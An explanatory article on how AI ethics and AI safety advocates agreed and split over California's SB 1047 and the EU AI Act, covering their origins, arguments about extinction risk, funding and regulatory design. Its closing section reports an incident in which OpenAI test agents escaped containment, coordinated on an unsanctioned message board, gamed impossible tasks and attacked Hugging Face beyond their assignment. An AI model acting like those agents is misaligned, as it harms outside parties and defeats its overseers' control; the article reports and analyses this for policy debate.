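# AI ethics and AI safety advocates over SB 1047 and the EU AI Act: where they joined forces and where they split

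## The two communities and the laws in dispute

AI ethics and AI safety are the usual names for two communities of researchers and campaigners who want governments to regulate the companies that build AI. AI ethics advocates work on harm that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, worse working conditions and the concentration of power in a few firms. AI safety advocates work on harm that very capable systems might cause on a huge scale, up to human extinction, through accidents, deliberate misuse or a loss of human control.

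Both communities became involved in debates over two pieces of legislation. The European Union passed the AI Act, a general law on AI to which lawmakers added rules for the most versatile models late in the drafting. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk from the most expensive models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

### Where the communities come from

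Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the safety community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI far more capable than people could end humanity. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into a technical research programme on problems such as systems that game their own reward or that people can no longer supervise. Effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good for a given amount of effort, supplied much of the moral argument. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, two of the main advocacy organisations, typically ask for safety tests before release, outside audits, protection against model theft, and a way to shut a model down.

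The ethics community grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology. Its researchers tend to see an AI system as something that absorbs existing inequality and spreads it, while safety researchers tend to blame a badly specified objective. Ethics organisations include the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), the AI Now Institute and AlgorithmWatch. They want companies to answer for the effects of their systems, and they want the people affected to have a say and a means of appeal. The two outlooks lead to different ideas of what regulation is for. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers and found that ethics research treats governance mainly as a way to assign liability, while safety research treats it mainly as a way to make systems technically reliable.

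How far apart the communities are depends on what one counts. Roytburg and Miller sorted 6,442 conference papers by keyword and report that 83.1% of co-author collaborations stay within one camp. But they also classify 51% of authors with two or more papers as "mixed", and the 83.1% seems to leave those people out, because together with the separate figures for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%), it fits a network that contains only the two pure groups. However, the "mixed" label is easy to get, since one fairness term in a paper on robustness is enough.

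Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh asked instead whether papers engage with the other field's ideas, and had a language model do most of the grading. It classified 95.4% of papers as "disengagement". This is weak evidence of hostility, because a paper on a fairness metric has no particular reason to discuss runaway AI. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, but few papers in either field did so (1.48% of ethics papers and 0.34% of safety papers).

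The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" are loose. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts them "for the sake of convenience" and notes that some people treat AI alignment, the attempt to make AI follow human values, as a third camp. Many people reject both labels or accept both. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI has both words in its name, and Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored SB 1047, campaigns for "safe and equitable AI". "Safety" also has a broader meaning in research than in lawmaking. Of the 2,182 safety papers that *Whose Safety?* (2026) examined, only 28 dealt with catastrophic risk. The safety advocates who lobbied for SB 1047 are a much narrower group than the researchers who publish on safety.

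### The organisations that belong to neither

Many groups outside AI ethics and AI safety took sides on these laws. Digital-rights groups such as Access Now and the European network EDRi are civil-liberties organisations, older and broader than either community, and they often side with AI ethics advocates. Labour unions, women's groups and children's groups also joined in, each for its own reasons. Economic Security California Action, which works on concentrated economic power, co-sponsored SB 1047. In a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, the group's director, Teri Olle, said it did so to hold Big Tech to account for its "outsized influence and unchecked power", and did not mention extinction.

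Whether the two communities worked together can depend on how one classifies some groups. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, from spring 2024, lists 41 supporters, most of them safety groups and technology start-ups. The others include an iron workers' council and Economic Security's national arm. If those two count as "AI ethics" groups, SB 1047 looks like a joint campaign from its first months. Otherwise, the list has almost no ethics presence, though ForHumanity, a charity that writes audit criteria for AI, is a debatable case. The analysis lists DAIR, AI Now and AlgorithmWatch as neither supporters nor opponents.

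Arguments need the same care, because an argument from present harms is poor evidence that the speaker is an AI ethics advocate. Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress, opposed SB 1047 because it focused on hypothetical dangers rather than demonstrable ones such as discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs, as Kohler (2024) recounts in *All Eyes on Sacramento*. An AI ethics advocate might say the same, but so might the head of a start-up who would prefer no rules on models.

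### Regulating a model and regulating its uses

For a long time, each AI system did one job. Engineers trained it on labelled examples of that job, and it often failed on data unlike those examples. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, cite a model that found brain tumours well in one medical centre's scans and much less well in another's. A general-purpose model learns from enormous amounts of text, images or other data, and people can then use it for many tasks. The AI Act defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of distinct tasks competently. ChatGPT is a product built on one. Under the Act, the company that develops the AI is the provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a bank sorting loan applications, is the deployer.

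Use regulation sets duties according to what a system is for. The AI Act began this way. It sorts applications into four bands. It bans a few applications, such as social scoring, places most of its duties on high-risk ones, requires only disclosure for some, and sets no specific obligations for the rest. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so it fits none of the bands, and Gstrein and colleagues say this is why it was so awkward to regulate under the Act.

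Model regulation puts duties on the developer regardless of what customers later do with the model. Such laws often define which models they cover by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rules apply. SB 1047 used one, together with a cost threshold of $100 million. Kohler contrasts the bill with a Colorado law that requires developers and deployers of high-risk systems to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In the same session, California also considered a bill regulating use, AB 2930, which would have required anyone using an automated tool for important decisions to assess its impact and notify the people affected. When critics told Wiener to address such harms, he pointed to the other bills and said, "You can't do everything in one bill" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*).

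One of the main disputes over SB 1047 was whether a law should govern models or their uses. Opponents told Goldman that developers would be held responsible for what customers did with a model. Newsom vetoed the bill for a related reason, saying it set strict standards based on size without properly considering whether a system was deployed in a risky setting.

In California in 2024, safety advocates generally favored regulating AI models and ethics advocates generally favored regulating their uses, but this division describes Europe poorly. In 2023, the European Parliament pressed for duties on general-purpose models partly to catch problems such as language bias early in development, before a model went into hundreds of products. Ethics advocates have good reason to want that, since a bank that buys a biased model cannot easily fix it.

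### How the two laws get made

The European Commission drafts EU laws and sends them to the directly elected Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit. Each may amend the draft in up to three rounds, called readings. The Council of the European Union's guide *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes the informal meetings, called trilogues, in which representatives of all three institutions look for a compromise. Parliament and Council must then formally approve an identical text. Advocates therefore have several institutions to persuade, and a demand that Parliament accepts can still be dropped in a trilogue. National governments, including those of France and Germany, challenged Parliament's approach to the AI Act at that stage.

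A California bill starts in one house of the state legislature, where it goes through committees and then a floor vote. Most bills need 21 votes in the Senate or 41 in the Assembly, according to the California State Capitol Museum. The second house repeats the process and usually amends the bill, in which case the first house votes again on the changes. The governor can then sign the bill, let it become law unsigned, or veto it. Two-thirds of both houses can override a veto. SB 1047 passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1, but the governor vetoed it.

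### Main events, 2021 to 2026

Gstrein and colleagues give the dates for the AI Act up to August 2025.

- 21 April 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.
- May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.
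- 14 June 2023: The European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models.
- 8 December 2023: EU negotiators reach a deal on the Act after a 36-hour session.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the Act by 523 votes to 46; the Council follows on 21 May.
- May 2024: The California Senate passes SB 1047.
- 12 July 2024: The EU publishes the AI Act in its Official Journal.
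- August 2024: The California Assembly passes SB 1047, as Fortune (2024) reported.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047 and convenes an expert group on frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time.
- 2 February 2025: The AI Act's bans take effect.
- 2 August 2025: Its rules for general-purpose models take effect.
- September 2025: SB 53, a narrower California law on catastrophic risk, takes SB 1047's place after industry lobbying had weakened it, as Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.
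- 27 July 2026: An EU amendment postponing many high-risk duties enters into force, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).
- 9 September 2026: Newsom signs SB 813 and AB 1405, on AI auditing, as Xinhua reported in *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).
- 18 September 2026: Newsom orders state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, as described by Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.
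- 30 September 2026: Newsom signs new worker protections, announced in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).
- 18 November 2026: California releases its next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
- 2 December 2026: New prohibitions under the AI Act take effect, on the timetable of AKOS, a Slovenian regulator.

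### Reading a list of supporters

Joint drafting is the best evidence of an alliance, because the two groups have had to agree on what they want. Sponsorship is nearly as strong, since a bill's sponsor in California is an outside organisation that promotes it and often helps to write it. SB 1047 had three sponsors. Co-signing a letter shows that both parties accepted the text, but it is weaker evidence because a third party may have written it, and a researcher's signature does not commit their employer. Registered support, a position that an organisation files with the legislature, is the weakest evidence because two groups can each file one without ever having spoken.

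Registered positions are also hard to see. CalMatters (2026) reported that the legislature does not post position letters online, although they are public records, so outsiders depend on brief testimony and the lists in committee analyses. Two bills to publish the letters failed in 2026 without a hearing.

The lists can leave out relevant groups. Under the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Committee Policy on Letters of Support and Opposition* (2026), staff list "oppose unless amended" as opposition but leave out "support if amended". A list would therefore include a trade association that wants a bill weakened, but may omit an ethics group that would back the bill if it also covered discrimination. Letters that arrive late or go only to another committee may also be left out, and an organisation that changes its mind stays listed under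 its old position until it writes again. Practice varies between committees. The California Senate Environmental Quality Committee's *Letters of Support and Opposition* excludes conditional letters of both kinds, and the California Senate Appropriations Committee lists no positions. These rules are recent, and the committees that handled SB 1047 in 2024 may have worked differently, but they are reason enough not to infer much from one missing name.

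An organization listed as a supporter may still want a rather different bill. The Future of Life Institute, for example, supported SB 1047 in spring 2024 but asked for a wider definition of harm and independent audits.

The EU procedure doesn't produce a single list of this kind, so the evidence there is mostly position papers and joint statements. In 2023 EDRi and its allies asked for more attention to fundamental rights in the AI Act, while the Future of Life Institute published a paper on how to define general-purpose AI. These were separate requests to the same lawmakers, so they don't prove that the groups were allied, though they don't rule it out.

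A group's silence is harder still to interpret. AlgorithmWatch, based in Berlin, had no obvious reason to write to California's legislature. American tax law limits how much lobbying a charity may do, and several groups on the California lists, such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, are separate lobbying arms, which a small research institute may not have. A group may also have spent its time on another bill, or have disliked this one without thinking it worth a fight. An organisation counts as an opponent only if it filed a letter against the bill, signed a statement against it, or told a reporter that it wanted the bill to fail.

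## The ethics critics' case against putting extinction risk first

AlgorithmWatch is missing from the California lists, but it signed a 2023 brief on the EU's rules for general-purpose models and has explained at length why it doesn't put extinction risk first. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) set out its position in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, saying that the organisation takes long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models. They agree that future people matter, but they object to effective altruism and longtermism, which they think have too much money and a poor method of setting priorities.

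AlgorithmWatch defines longtermism as the idea that far-future effects should dominate decisions. Many people who accept the label hold a milder view. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply to critics of longtermism and related movements, defines it as the belief that such effects are one of the most important considerations in ethics. AlgorithmWatch's arguments are much stronger against longtermism as it defines the term than against this milder view.

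### Determinism and false precision

Loi and colleagues begin with technological determinism, the assumption that technology advances along a set path whatever people decide. People in these debates first treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities, as something that might exist one day. They then plan as though it will, and policy becomes a matter of preparing for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company knows how to build AGI. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse call it a "tempting" plan to align a superintelligent AI and then have it solve humanity's other problems. Loi and colleagues complain that people who reason like this no longer ask what kinds of AI they want, or who should build it and under what limits. People who reason this way also tend to overlook effects such as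 data centres' use of energy and water.

This criticism fits company executives better than it fits safety campaigners. The paper's example of pessimistic determinism is an article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky demands that governments shut down AI development, but someone who thought AGI was inevitable would have little reason to ask for that. The criticism does apply to people who assume AGI will be built and want only to make it safe.

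The next argument concerns expected value, which is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability. If even a 1% chance of extinction affects a practically endless series of future generations, no harm to people alive today can compete with it. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a government can afford one of two programmes. Fixing faulty hospital software would certainly prevent 100,000 deaths. A programme of AI safety research would slightly lower the probability of human extinction. How many lives the research saves, on average, depends on two guesses:

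| People counted | Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion (alive now) | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 trillion (now and in future) | 1 in a million | 1 million |
| 1 trillion (now and in future) | 1 in a billion | 1,000 |
| 10,000 trillion (now and in future) | 1 in a billion | 10 million |

The better choice changes from row to row, depending on two numbers that nobody can measure. A large enough guess about the future population would outweigh any number of deaths the software fix prevented. Someone would have to convert discrimination or unlawful surveillance into a number of lives before including it in the table.

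Loi and colleagues object that the probabilities in these calculations are opinions. People can estimate a coin's odds by tossing it thousands of times, but nobody has watched thousands of societies build AGI, so surveys on the subject collect AI researchers' personal judgments. The objection is weak in theory, since decision theorists have worked with subjective probabilities since at least the 1950s and governments have to rely on them for any event without a precedent. But it is a strong objection to these calculations, because multiplying a guess by a trillion also multiplies the error in it.

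They also suspect a bias towards dangers with short, easily modelled causal chains, though they admit that showing this would take empirical research. In one longer chain, human rights violations might erode democracy, and a weakened democracy might then fail to coordinate against an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as misaligned AI. CEPS (2024), a Brussels think tank, also questioned whether a rogue superintelligence is the most likely worst case. Longtermists can easily accept this objection. Ozy Brennan, for example, argues that war and political instability make a dangerous AI race more likely, so what is good for people now is usually good for the long run.

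### Rights and company interests

Loi and colleagues argue that a policy of preventing human extinction only looks neutral between moral views. Almost everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but the method behind the policy favours whatever people can count. Suppose a government wants to scan all private messages to catch anyone using AI to design a pathogen. An expected-value calculation treats the loss of privacy as a harm that a large enough cut in risk will outweigh. On a rights-based view like that of the philosopher Robert Nozick, whom they cite, a right limits what the government may do, whatever the benefits. Someone who thinks of privacy in that way gives up their position by accepting the calculation, because it assumes that privacy can be outweighed.

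Longtermists can reply that Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have tried to make the case for longtermism without assuming that only consequences matter. Loi and colleagues reject this attempt in a footnote, saying it still treats people as bearers of value and not as ends in themselves, but they don't argue the point at length.

They conclude that the near-term and long-term perspectives "remain structurally at odds", though they do not think the two are incompatible. In principle, work on accountability and research on long-term safety could inform each other, but not when one side's method gives overwhelming weight to extinction. This condition matters a good deal for any alliance, because it means the conclusion doesn't apply to safety advocates whose arguments don't depend on counting future generations.

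The paper's final argument is that longtermism suits AI companies. If AI stays controllable, profits are safe, and if it doesn't, profits no longer matter. Either way, the risk costs a company nothing in the near term, while paying for safety research makes the company look responsible. Loi and colleagues offer thin evidence that companies neglect more immediate harms, based on a reading of job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025. The argument also fails to distinguish extinction risk from laws about it. Extinction may not threaten this year's profits, but compulsory audits and liability would, and the industry lobbied hard against SB 1047.

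Kayser-Bril (2026), AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, put the charge more sharply in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*. The essay starts with the American tobacco executives who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives found a better method in talking about enormous future dangers while politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 did not stop their own work. That September, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the extinction warning, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Some months later, she pushed to weaken the AI Act.

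Kayser-Bril overstates the companies' role, though the sequence of events is suggestive. Safety groups organized both of the 2023 warnings, including the one in May that he attributes to the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. He doesn't claim there was a plot, and thinks it more likely that executives saw a useful story and adopted it. The Nation offered better evidence by pointing out that Altman had threatened to take OpenAI out of the EU if it went ahead with regulation, while proposing rules that only well-funded companies could meet. Gebru and her co-authors on the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had also argued that the March letter distracted from present harms, a claim researchers have since tested with surveys.

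### TESCREAL and corporate power

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres object to building AGI at all. They coined the word TESCREAL for seven outlooks that overlap in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The goals of these movements include enhancing the human body, settling space and creating minds greater than our own. In a paper that DAIR summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they trace the values behind AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and argue that its racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among the people building AGI. They say that the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, and that talk of "safety" helps the builders avoid accountability.

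The paper also makes an engineering argument unrelated to eugenics. According to the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, engineers can evaluate a system built for a specific application by standard methods, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. A safety advocate could accept both this argument and its conclusion that companies shouldn't build AGI.

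Ozy Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay causes deaths, yet both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that minds descended from ours should spread across the stars. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as holding them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without wanting to settle space. Torres also objects that longtermists would see the trillions of people never born, rather than the 8 billion dead, as the worst part of an AI catastrophe. Brennan answers that climate policy already involves sacrifices for people not yet born. Brennan also notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. That position is closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of most people in either community.

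The AI Now Institute bases its case less on anyone's philosophy than on corporate power. In *Artificial Power*, Kate Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) argue that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech. They want people to ask whether OpenAI's unaccountable power is good for society, rather than whether ChatGPT is useful. The report's chapter on AGI calls it "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that will supposedly solve everything justifies any harm along the way. The chapter's example is Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate, arguing that people won't coordinate to stop climate change and that AGI has the best chance of solving it. They argue that talk of existential risk also helps the industry by making flawed products sound all-powerful and encouraging an arms race with China.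 In their view, it also pushes aside people who know the places where AI is used, such as nurses and parents of schoolchildren.

AI Now supported this with doubts about the technology, citing a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey dates from early 2025, and models have improved so much since then that these doubts are now the weakest part of AI Now's case. The argument about power doesn't depend on these doubts because, if anything, a company with a more capable system has more power to abuse.

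The argument about power also did not require anyone to oppose laws on catastrophic risk. The people Kate Brennan and colleagues thank for contributions and feedback include both Gebru and Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored SB 1047 the year before.

### Money and access

Critics often add that safety advocates are unusually rich and well connected. Loi and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. Most of the foundation's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Future of Life Institute had $2.4 million at the start of 2021. That May, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave it Shiba Inu coins that brought in $665.8 million by the institute's own count, according to Bordelon's Politico article *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (2024).

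The size of Buterin's gift doesn't show how much the institute spent on lobbying. Most of the gift was still unspent in 2024, and the institute had spent $180,000 lobbying Congress the year before. Its spokesman, Ben Cumming, said this was tiny next to what Big Tech spends against regulation. The institute has since expanded its advocacy, with an $8 million advertising campaign in five states in 2026, according to Space War. Buterin, its largest known donor, doesn't seem to dictate its politics. He has distanced himself from the move into advocacy and warned that well-funded lobbying can backfire, according to Particle.news' *Vitalik Buterin Breaks With Future of Life Institute Over AI Lobbying*.

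Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It paid them through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it had effectively created. Each of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Open Philanthropy also gave more than $15 million to the think tank RAND and $5.2 million to the Center for AI Safety. It had ties to AI companies as well. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic, and one of the foundation's senior staff sat on Anthropic's board.

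This is the best support for AI Now's claim that people who fear AI have helped speed it up. It is weaker evidence that the companies were writing the laws. Horizon said it did not select fellows for their views, and it placed nine in Republican offices and six in Democratic ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Loi and colleagues point to a fellow who joined Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022, before Schumer picked Heinrich to help lead on AI. That shows a channel of influence, but they don't identify anything the fellow changed.

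Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, warned that requiring licences to build advanced AI would entrench the few firms able to get them. The companies also disagreed about licensing. Altman supported it, which fits Raji's concern, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it because it looked "like picking winners".

Politico reported, according to the Armenian site NEWS.am, that the Future of Life Institute opened a Brussels office in 2021 and, with a team of three, influenced some of the most disputed parts of the AI Act. It won arguments against Google and Microsoft. The institute also wanted a wider ban on AI that manipulates people, because the draft covered only "subliminal" methods. An existential-risk group was therefore lobbying against one of the immediate harms that Loi and colleagues say existential-risk funding can crowd out.

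The ethics critics have wealthy funders too. DAIR started in 2021 with $3.7 million from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, among others. In November 2023 the White House announced that ten foundations, including Ford and the Omidyar Network, would commit more than $200 million to AI work in the public interest. The Omidyar Network's money comes from the founder of eBay, so technology fortunes have paid for both sides. In September 2023 Public Citizen, the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups held a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, but part of Raji's complaint was that the effective altruists were far better coordinated.

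### Probabilities, motives and attention

Safety advocates can reject the far-future arithmetic and keep their conclusion. Ozy Brennan writes that people who worry about AI generally expect very powerful systems well before 2100, and that philosophers in these movements usually treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. The best-known warnings of 2025, *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, do not rely on such probabilities. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), which is critical of both, describes them as predicting near-certain disaster within a decade.

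One estimate that Loi and colleagues mention puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. Suppose that such a catastrophe would kill everyone, and that a law could cut the chance to 4%. On average the law would save 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, 800 times as many as the hospital software would, so even someone who gave no weight to future generations would want it.

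However, this reply depends far more on the 5% estimate than the longtermist argument does. A longtermist who counts trillions of future people can be wrong about the probability by a factor of a thousand and still conclude that extinction risk comes first. If only people alive today count, cutting the risk by one in a million saves an expected 8,000 lives, and the hospital comes first. The objection that nobody has a sound method for estimating the probability therefore weakens the near-term argument more than the longtermist one. Ozy Brennan accepts that the real disagreement is about facts and says that philosophy "doesn't really enter into it". That goes too far, because a person could accept the 5% and still refuse to let the government read everyone's messages.

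Funding sources don't settle the argument either. Tobacco executives had an obvious motive to doubt that smoking was dangerous, but they were wrong because smoking causes cancer. A donor's stake in Anthropic is a good reason to check a claim about extinction carefully, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. The same applies to claims about discrimination from researchers funded by the Ford Foundation.

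The critics have a stronger case about funding, which affects the arguments lawmakers hear. A RAND spokesman quoted in Politico's Washington report said analysts can discuss catastrophic risks and AI's other effects at the same time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, doubted that Congress could. He expected it to act once on AI and then stop paying attention.

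## The safety advocates' case for laws on catastrophic risk

If lawmakers act only once on AI, safety advocates want them to address the harms that nobody can put right afterwards. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan can reverse its decision and compensate the applicant, though often it doesn't. A company whose model helped someone start a pandemic could not bring back the dead, and the damages would bankrupt it before it had paid all the survivors. Regulators normally tighten the rules after each accident, which is a poor method when a single accident could kill millions of people.

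While EU negotiators were settling the AI Act, Brakel and Uuk (2023) argued for the Future of Life Institute, in *FLI Position Paper*, that governments should manage unpredictable risks "ex-ante", meaning before the harm occurs. Their model was commercial aviation, where heavy regulation coincided with an 83% fall in fatality risk between 1998 and 2008 while passenger traffic grew by 5% a year. That is decent evidence that strict rules needn't destroy an industry, but the comparison is less useful for irreversible harm, because aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes. An industry lobbyist used the same comparison against SB 1047, telling Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, that airlines have "established best practices" while AI is still changing too quickly.

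Irreversibility also doesn't determine how strict a law should be, because delaying a model that speeds up medical research may lead to deaths, which are irreversible too. So the argument still needs some estimate of how likely a catastrophe is, which the ethics critics say nobody can supply. It is strongest for precautions that take little effort, such as writing a safety plan or reporting an accident, because even a small risk would justify those.

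### A few companies in a race

Brakel and Uuk would put most duties on the companies that build general-purpose models, because those companies have the money and knowledge to comply. They cite an estimate that OpenAI had 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the United Kingdom. Because so few companies build these models, a law can be demanding and still affect few firms. When Lovely wrote about SB 1047, the bill applied only to models that would use more computing power than any known model.

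However, the leading companies don't keep their advantage for long. According to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026), many people think openly available models are three to six months behind the best closed ones. A duty on the leading companies may give others some warning of a new danger, but it won't stop a less careful developer from creating the same danger half a year later.

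Safety advocates don't expect a careful company to hold back by itself, because it would lose customers to its competitors. Suppose two companies each have a model ready, and a proper safety test takes three months. If both test, neither falls behind, but if only one tests, the other has three months of customers to itself. Each company does better by skipping the test, whatever its rival does, provided that most of the harm from an accident would fall on other people. Both might prefer that both test, but neither can bring that about alone. A law that makes both of them test removes the disadvantage of being careful, at least among the companies it covers. SB 1047 would have applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based.

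There is some evidence that companies behave this way. Lovely reports that companies have not fully kept their voluntary safety commitments, and quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic calling corporate incentives "horrendously warped, including ours". In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during tests. According to the passage quoted by Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, the executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. The reply shows pressure to meet a deadline, which fits the competition argument, but a company without rivals can set reckless deadlines too.

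The argument implies that companies trapped in a race should welcome a law that binds their rivals, but in 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Anthropic asked for extensive changes. OpenAI said it preferred federal rules, which would be consistent with wanting every company bound. Still, the opposition suggests that the companies valued their freedom to move fast more than a guarantee that others would slow down.

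### What the law would ask of developers

Safety advocates also argue that existing law applies too late. Discrimination law applies to decisions that affect somebody, privacy law applies to personal data, and product liability usually applies only after a product has injured a person or damaged property. A model that a company is still testing internally may involve none of these. Such a model has no deployer yet, and often only the developer knows what it can do, so nearly all the measures that safety advocates propose put duties on the developer.

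Lawmakers first have to decide which models to cover. They would ideally pick out the dangerous ones, but nobody can measure a model's danger before it exists. A company can, however, estimate its training compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, slightly above the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 1047. With half as much text, it would need 6 × 10²⁵ and escape the law. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and it costs a great deal of money, so a high threshold catches the likeliest sources of new dangers and spares universities and small companies.

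Compute is still only a proxy for danger. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, so a fixed threshold exempts more capable models over time. A threshold based on training compute also ignores how many copies of a model the company runs at once. Brakel and Uuk defined general-purpose systems by the range of tasks they could do, without a compute threshold. They wanted the same duties for all of these systems because they feared that companies would rearrange their business to fall into any lighter category. The law that Californian safety advocates defended in 2024 was therefore narrower than what the Future of Life Institute had asked Europe for a year earlier.

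A developer covered by such a law would write a safety plan describing what it will test for and what it will do if a test goes badly. The main dispute is over when the state may enforce the plan. SB 1047 originally required "reasonable assurance", before any harm, that a model wouldn't cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wanted developers to design their own plans and to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe. Fear of liability might make a company careful in advance, but anyone who takes the irreversibility argument seriously has to think Anthropic's version is too weak.

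Outside testing is meant to stop companies from judging their own systems. The Council's draft of the AI Act would have let providers of general-purpose systems assess themselves, but Brakel and Uuk wanted the assessment done by a "notified body", an independent organisation that a government has authorised to check compliance. They also proposed giving developers a duty to limit misuse, which would mean checking who their business customers are and cutting off any who misused a model.

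Regulators also need to hear about problems that tests miss. Under an incident-reporting rule, a developer must tell the government when a model does something dangerous, even if no one outside the company has noticed. Whistleblower protection covers employees who come forward when the company doesn't report a problem, since they may be the only people who know about it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

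The most common objection to the safety advocates' case was Zoe Lofgren's, that SB 1047 dealt with hypothetical dangers. Wiener and the bill's co-sponsors replied that they were worried about catastrophes far short of extinction. The bill's threshold was mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. In 2024 neither side could cite a major accident as evidence.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without a person approving each step. Hundreds of these agents got out of the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Perrigo reported that nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to do this, and that it took the company several days to find out.

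OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and had started looking for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined in anyway.

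This is strong evidence that loss of control is not just hypothetical. The agents cooperated for days on something nobody had asked for, and they harmed another company. The attack also supports the case for regulating developers. Greenblatt (2026) explains, in a summary under the same title, that the main model involved was an internal one and that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. A law on how customers use AI would have barely applied to an experiment with no customer. A duty to test before release might also have come too late, because the harm happened during testing.

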